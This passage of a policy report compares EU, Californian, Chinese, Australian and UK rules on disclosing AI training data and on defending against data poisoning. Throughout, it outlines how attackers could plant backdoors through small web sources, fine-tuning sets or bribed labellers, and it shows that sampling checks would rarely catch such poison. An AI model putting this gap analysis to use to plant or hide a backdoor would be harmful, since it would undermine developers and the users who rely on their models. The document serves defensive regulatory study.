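One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on quality management and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, companies have no agreed measure of how much protection against poisoning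 is enough.

### The EU's public summaries

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers have had to publish a summary of their models' training content since 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Its new powers include evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

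Developers have to use a European Commission template. It covers public and private data sets, crawled websites, user data, data written by models, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. None of its headings concerns the people who labelled or rated the data. For crawled text, developers list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content, and small companies give a shorter list. Developers name individual public data sets only if they make up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that kind.

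Those limits keep the summary readable, but they exclude the data sources an attacker is most likely to poison. A lapsed domain with a few hundred images would almost never make the top 10 per cent, and a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples would be far too small to be named.

Many developers were slow to publish summaries. When Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for them in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that didn't claim to be one. None were from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The number grew quickly as enforcement approached. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that some of the same researchers run, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that had none but that the lab thought should have had one.

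The tracker gives the highest grades to small, open projects such as Apertus, a Swiss model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. The lab designed these grades largely for people who want to enforce copyright or privacy rights, so a good grade doesn't mean a summary would help trace poisoned data.

But some of the omissions would matter to an investigator. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none listed the websites they had crawled. Common Crawl gained tens of thousands of the Pravda network's articles in the year to November 2025, so a reader who doesn't know which version a developer used can't tell whether its model could have learned from them.

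The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission doesn't plan to audit the training content behind each summary, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

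Developers must also keep confidential technical documentation on where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office can request this documentation. Open models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. The documentation doesn't have to include a hash or download time for each item, but it comes closer to what defenders need than any other record of pretraining data that EU law requires in December 2026.

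### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public there, and to companies that substantially modify such a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. It covers systems released since 2022. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and national-security systems supplied only to federal bodies.

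Developers must post a "high-level summary" that covers 12 points. Five are relevant to poisoning: the sources or owners of the data sets, the period of collection, the date of first use, any cleaning, and any use of model-generated data. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels but not who applied them. A developer could therefore comply by disclosing that labellers marked text as "harmful" or "harmless", without naming the firm that employed them.

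Even the disclosure of sources may reveal little. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether developers could simply list their sources without indicating who supplied which data set. If so, a developer that bought all its data through a broker might have to name only the broker. The bill's history favours a loose reading, since legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after opponents objected to earlier drafts.

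The large developers have complied by publishing general descriptions of their training data. According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI posted a short document that lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific data set. Someone who discovered a poisoned data set couldn't use these documents to find out which models had trained on it.

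AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to US$2,500 per violation. The total would be trivial for a large developer if a missing summary counts as one violation, but it could be large if each user counts as a separate violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they can't collect the penalties.

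Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it takes the company's property. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

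xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force meanwhile. Its decision could affect other states too, because the Institute for Law & AI expects it to shape how courts treat AI transparency laws in general.

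### China's rules on sources and annotators

China regulates how training data is labelled. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider must use data from lawful sources and take steps to make it more accurate. If people label the data, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and check a sample of their work. Officials can require providers to explain their labelling rules and the sources, scale and types of their training data. They can also order corrections or suspend a service, and other Chinese laws provide for fines.

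A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, added detailed requirements, and a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider has to sample each source before collecting from it, reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful, and sample again after collection. It also has to keep collection records for material it gathers itself and contracts for material it buys.

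The document treats labellers as a security concern. They must pass a test before they start, and the provider can withdraw their permission to work. Nobody may both label and review in the same task, and a reviewer must approve every label used to teach the model safe behaviour. Providers must also allow enough time for each task. A second 2025 standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers only the security of data labelling.

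Separating the two roles would make bribery harder, because a dishonest labeller would need a reviewer to help or be careless. The time requirement also reflects a link between working conditions and data quality that the EU and Californian laws do not address. Neither rule would stop a manager from changing the labels after review.

The sampling rules are much weaker against a backdoor. They look for banned content, which includes political material, and a poisoned page may contain nothing illegal. The amount of poison is also far too small. The 2024 document requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, of which 96 per cent must pass. If 250 poisoned documents were mixed into 2 billion, the chance that the sample included even one would be about

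4,000 × 250 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If an inspector did find one and recognised it, the data set would still pass, because the rules allow 160 failures.

### Cyber-security law and government contracts

Australia has no equivalent of these laws. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which would have required developers to manage the quality and provenance of their data. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute.

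The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is the existing law most likely to reach an AI supplier. It covers operators of essential assets such as power grids, hospitals, ports and some data centres. Many of them must run a risk-management programme that deals with hazards from cyber attacks, staff and suppliers, and they must report serious cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours. Operators that break these rules can face civil penalties.

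An electricity company that uses AI to balance its network would therefore have good reason to ask where the model came from and who could have altered it. But the legal duty is the electricity company's, so the AI developer would normally answer only because its customer insisted. The Act could cover a developer directly if it stored or processed important data for such operators. The Act has no specific provisions on training data, and a backdoor that had not yet caused trouble might not count as a reportable incident.

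Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend existing security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Regulators could also designate individual suppliers as critical. The most serious breaches could cost a company £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, written while the bill was in committee in the House of Commons, suggests that the new categories could include AI supply chains. But a firm that labels pictures in Nairobi for a developer in California probably wouldn't fit any of these categories.

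Contracts can fill part of this gap without new legislation. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper advises buyers of AI to demand warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear allocation of liability. Governments buy enough software to make such terms normal. The EU has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, including clauses on data governance based on Article 10. A city council could therefore impose similar duties on a supplier before the law requires them.

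The supplier can promise to check its labelling firms and pass the same terms on to them, but contracts don't bind the strangers who control most web data. A warranty that web data contains no poison would mostly determine who pays after an attack, since no developer can be sure the promise is true.

| Law | Who is bound | What they must do | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Routes it could catch |
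|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 10 and 15, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Document sources and labelling; guard against poisoning | Regulators, who can also inspect the data | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Potentially all, in the systems covered |
| EU general-purpose rules, in force | Developers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary; keep technical documentation | The public; the AI Office on request | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Large shared data sets, once someone finds the poison |
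| California's AB 2013, in force | Developers of public generative AI | Publish 12 points | The public | Probably US$2,500 per violation | Almost none, at the current level of detail |
| China's rules, in force | Providers of public generative AI | Sample sources; train, separate and check labellers | Regulators | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Crude poison from the web; some dishonest labelling |
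| Australia's infrastructure Act, in force | Operators of critical assets | Manage supplier and staff risks; report incidents | Government | Civil penalties | Any that an operator's own checks reveal |
| UK bill, as introduced | Essential services and some of their suppliers | Meet security standards; report incidents | Regulators | £17 million or 4% of turnover | Mainly tampering with stored data or models |
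| Procurement terms | Suppliers that sign them | Whatever the contract requires | The buyer | Damages or loss of the contract | Suppliers and their subcontractors |

### Public summaries or confidential records

Suppose a security researcher discovers 300 web pages that plant a backdoor in models trained on them. The public summaries would show that dozens of developers use Common Crawl, but not which of their models were trained on those pages. A regulator with the right powers could send the pages' addresses and hashes to every large developer and require each to search its records. This wouldn't require the developers to publish anything or the regulator to hold the data.

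Shen and colleagues call this kind of search "membership access" and note that no current policy requires it. They have copyright and privacy in mind, but it would be at least as useful against poisoning. Developers would have to look for near copies as well as exact matches. If anyone could run a search, attackers could check whether their own pages were in the training data, which is a reason to restrict access to regulators and approved researchers.

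A regulator would also have to trust the developer's account of its training data, since a model's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what it was trained on. As a safeguard, the developer could give the regulator a single hash of its complete data list before training starts, so that it couldn't later remove an embarrassing entry without changing the hash. This wouldn't prove that the model was trained on that list and nothing else, but cryptographers are working on ways to prove it.

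The public summaries give defenders only a rough idea of sources and dates. Defenders also need hashes, labellers' codes, and records of who handled the data and which models were trained on it, which belong in confidential files. No law described here clearly requires all of these records. Article 10 could come closest, depending on standards that are still missing.

Some details are still worth publishing. If a developer names the Common Crawl release it used, for example, researchers can search that release for poison, and attackers can't add pages to it because it is already fixed. Shen and colleagues also want developers to disclose who labels their data and how those workers are paid, and find no current AI transparency law that requires this.

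Another advantage of public disclosure is that it doesn't depend entirely on one regulator's diligence, though it is of little use if nobody checks it. Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with American food labels. In 1994, the US food regulator tested products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later abandoned the random tests. Checking a summary of several trillion words of training data is much harder than measuring the vitamins in food.

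### The case against detailed duties

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the burden without reducing it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems. That estimate covers all the duties, not only those on data. The sum would be negligible for a large developer but could matter to a start-up with several products.

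Keeping basic records need not cost much. A standard hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 2 billion web pages would take about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The larger expense is staff time spent investigating suppliers, documenting each processing step and answering regulators. A law could limit that expense by requiring automatic logs for all data but human checks only for small, influential data sets, such as those used in fine-tuning.

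The trade-secret objection to public disclosure is partly valid. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a detailed list, since the choice of data contributes a good deal to the performance of some of the best-performing models. It is much less plausible for the broad categories that developers have published so far. Confidential records avoid most of the problem if the regulator can keep them safe.

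Copyright gives developers another reason to disclose little about their training data. A developer that names its sources precisely may give evidence to people who want to sue it, and Shen and colleagues point out that it could rationally accept the small risk of a penalty under AB 2013 instead. A security law could avoid this conflict by barring the regulator from passing the records to copyright claimants. Authors and publishers would reasonably object that the state was helping to hide possible infringements from them.

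The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that these duties prevent poisoning. Confirmed attacks are too rare for anyone to measure a decline, and the most important EU duties haven't taken effect. In some laboratory experiments, poisoned data passed every filter tested, which counts against any rule that treats filtering as sufficient. A company might also spend security money on paperwork for inspectors instead of on testing its models.

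Regulators could at least test whether a developer's records can trace poisoned data. With the developer's consent, they could place a few hundred harmless, marked pages in a source the developer uses, wait for the next training run, and then reveal the address of one page. The developer would have to find the rest and list every model trained on them. A developer that could do this in a day would be much better prepared for a real attack than one that needed three months, regardless of their public summaries.
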